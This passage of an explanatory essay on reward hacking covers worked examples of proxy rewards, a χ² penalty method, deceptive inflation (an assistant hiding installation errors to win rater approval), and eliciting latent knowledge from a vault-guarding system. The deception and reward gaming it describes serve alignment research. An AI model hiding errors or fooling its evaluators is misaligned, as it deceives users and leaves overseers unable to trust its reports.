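People could distinguish these three rewards by comparing whole runs, because they would see whether the robot slipped. Such comparisons contain more information if people sometimes make mistakes. Someone who always prefers trip A to B and B to C reveals only the order. But if they pick A over B 95 percent of the time and B over C only 55 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the gap between A and B is about 15 times as large as the gap between B and C. A car needs the relative sizes of these gaps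 to decide whether B is better than a gamble between A and C.

That conclusion depends on the formula being correct. If the 45 percent who chose C were tired or misread the question, the estimated gap is wrong, and more answers of the same kind will only make it look more certain. Comparisons also contain no information about situations that training can't reach, such as the lava in the inverse reward design example.

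### Why correlation is weak evidence

Designers often defend a proxy by showing that it is correlated with the goal in the behaviour they have tested. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this argument. Their definition requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a known policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the known policy produces.

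*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of how a proxy can pass such a test and still do harm. In the example, a language model can give one of three answers to a prompt. The reward is 0.6 times the probability that the answer is acceptable plus 0.4 times a score for an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | Frequency before training | True acceptance | Irrelevant score | Reward |
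|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the average acceptance is 0.743, and the correlation between reward and acceptance is 0.88, which would please most designers. But the third answer has the highest reward, so with enough optimisation the model always gives it, and acceptance falls to 0.4.

With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, weighted by λ, each answer's new frequency is proportional to its old frequency times e^(reward/λ), so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Gans gives only the starting and final acceptance, but the values in between follow from this formula. The last column below comes from a guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved.

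| Penalty weight λ | Third answer | Average reward | True acceptance | Guaranteed acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.799 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.829 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 0.542 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 0.370 |

At first, training mostly replaces the second answer with the first, and acceptance improves. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, training can raise the reward further only by giving the third answer more often. The reward rises by just 0.018 from its value at λ = 0.02 to its maximum, while acceptance falls by more than half.

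The guarantee is:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

Both gains are relative to the known policy, and each is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under that policy. The correlation is r, and χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the known policy's. With r = 0.88, a model that always gives the third answer has a χ² of 49 and a proxy gain of 1.25. The formula allows a loss of up to 2.39 standard deviations, or 0.373, and the real loss is 0.343. With λ = 0.1, χ² is 0.36, and the formula guarantees an improvement.

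To use the formula, however, one needs the correlation with the true reward, so somebody has to measure the goal, at least for ordinary behaviour. Rare behaviour makes this difficult. A random sample of 50 answers from the original model has a 36 percent chance of missing the third answer. With only the first two answers in the sample, the correlation would be exactly 1 and, by the formula, no penalty would be needed. If the new policy does something that the known policy never does, the formula gives no guarantee.

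Laidlaw and colleagues turned the formula into a training method that penalises χ², and tested it in several simulated environments. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in four of them. In the chatbot test, a large reward model stood in for the goal.

| Task | Known policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
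| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty prevented hacking in all four tasks. It achieved most of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks, but little in the pandemic task, because it kept the policy close to one that wasn't very good. The results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, since they are for the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A designer who couldn't measure the true reward couldn't have chosen the weight this way, although the method worked over a fairly wide range of weights.

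A penalty that keeps a new policy close to a known one can cover the policy's choices alone or also the situations they lead to. Language-model developers usually penalise changes in the model's choices. In the insulin task, a policy can make nearly the same choices as the known one, giving slightly less insulin each time, and still push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Training with a penalty on choices alone did not improve on the known policy in either the insulin or the pandemic task. The χ² penalty covers both choices and situations. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, covering the situations as well makes no difference.

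### Goals the evaluator can't see

The guarantee assumes that somebody can observe the true reward at least some of the time. The simulated robot hand that hovered in front of an object fooled its evaluators because they saw it from only one angle. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports both the problem and a simple fix, which was to add thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. The fix worked because the researchers knew where the hand was and what the evaluators were missing.

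Raters of AI agents often miss much of what the agents do. An assistant may read web pages and run commands that its user never sees, and still receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an agent learns from such ratings.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" gives the example of an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can hide any error messages by adding a short instruction to a command. Suppose a failed installation is worth −3 if the error is visible and −5 if it is hidden, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. A rater who thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 20 percent values that log at 0.2 ×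 (−5) = −1, which is better than the −3 for a visible error. Training will then favour hiding errors, as it will with any rater who puts the chance below 60 percent.

Once the assistant has learned to hide every error, an empty log always means a failure. A rater who knew this would value an empty log at −5, and the problem would disappear. Lang and colleagues show that the ratings would be right on average if raters knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, though raters who knew that much would hardly need the log.

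Raters can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the rater assumes that no message means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

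They call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that at least one must occur if the best policy doesn't look best to the raters and the policy that looks best to them isn't the best. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the raters.

A training program could try to correct for what the rater can't see. This works in the second example because the ratings and the rater's beliefs together determine the goal. It may not work in the first, where the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the rater considers both cases equally likely and values that log at 6, more ratings can't show whether both cases are worth 6 or one is worth 12 and the other nothing.

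Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four simulated cases. Standard training found the best policy in none of them. The corrected version found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. They had given the program the simulated rater's exact beliefs, which nobody would have for a real person.

### Asking the system what it knows

The assistant in these examples has information that its rater lacks, so the rater might ask for it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines this idea by imagining an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

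To predict the video correctly, the system must somehow account for the picture. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply the right answers only for simple cases in which they understand what happened, but the researchers hope the reporter will also answer truthfully in harder cases.

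Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator answers from the system's own information about the vault, while the human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people. If some of the training answers are wrong, the human simulator does better because it reproduces the mistakes. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

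More cameras would help, and the report recommends many independent sensors. But it cautions against relying on them, since a more capable system might find a plan that fools them all. It also warns that it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if feedback depends only on a system's behaviour, no way of training the system is certain to make it honest, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about these measurements, but not its answers about whether the sun was shining, which nobody recorded.

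The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings, or methods that usually succeed, and both approaches have made some progress. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) sets up a game in which one language model knows something it doesn't state and another tries to discover it. Some of the methods it tests read the first model's internal activity. Because the researchers know the secret, they can tell which methods work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is. In use, the model answers as if for an ideal evaluator. No such evaluator took part in the training, so this relies on the model extending the pattern correctly.

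In its report, ARC was optimistic that within a year it would make significant progress or understand why the problem was hard. More than two years later, Lang and colleagues still described it as unsolved.

### What would support or undermine each approach

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Some think developers can manage by repeatedly correcting the reward, using measures that don't share its faults. OpenAI did this with the robot hand, and its promised tests for sycophancy follow the same approach. The audits proposed by Moya and colleagues support this view in theory. So does *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which proves that its repaired rewards are no longer hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) offers an audit that can find a dangerous verifier before training begins,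 and tests it on synthetic tasks for which the correct verdict is known.

Developers could test this view by planting faults in rewards and asking a separate team to find them. If the team kept finding nearly all of them as the trained models became more capable, that would be good evidence for repeated correction. If serious faults regularly passed every independent check and were discovered only by accident, that would be evidence against it. The measures also have to be independent in substance, which OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT‑4o were not.

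Christiano and colleagues doubt that correction will be enough once AI systems make plans that people can't follow, and the theorem of Friedl and colleagues supports their concern. Researchers can also test it experimentally if they know the correct answers and hide them from the evaluators. They can train models on questions that the evaluators can check, then test them on questions that the evaluators can't. The concern is justified if more capable models increasingly give answers that the evaluators would believe, and weaker if the models keep giving true answers.

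Such a result would probably not satisfy ARC, which wants a method that works even in the worst case and calls the success of extra sensors "at best an empirical contingency". The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as enough proof. A good record in tests seems a sensible standard for a system whose mistakes people can find and fix later, but it is much less reassuring if a single undetected failure could be catastrophic.

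A third group would treat the reward as uncertain evidence of the goal, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do in inverse reward design. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a similar idea during training by weakening updates where the reward is likely to be far from the goal. Gans recommends a larger λ when developers can't avoid training a preference into the model. A larger λ also limits how much a faulty reward can change the model.

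This approach works only if the system is uncertain mainly where its reward is wrong. It would be encouraging if agents asked for help or held back mostly in situations where the reward later proved wrong. The approach would have failed if they were confident in those situations, or asked so often that people stopped answering. In Gans's example, a system that had never come across the third answer would have had no reason to doubt its reward.
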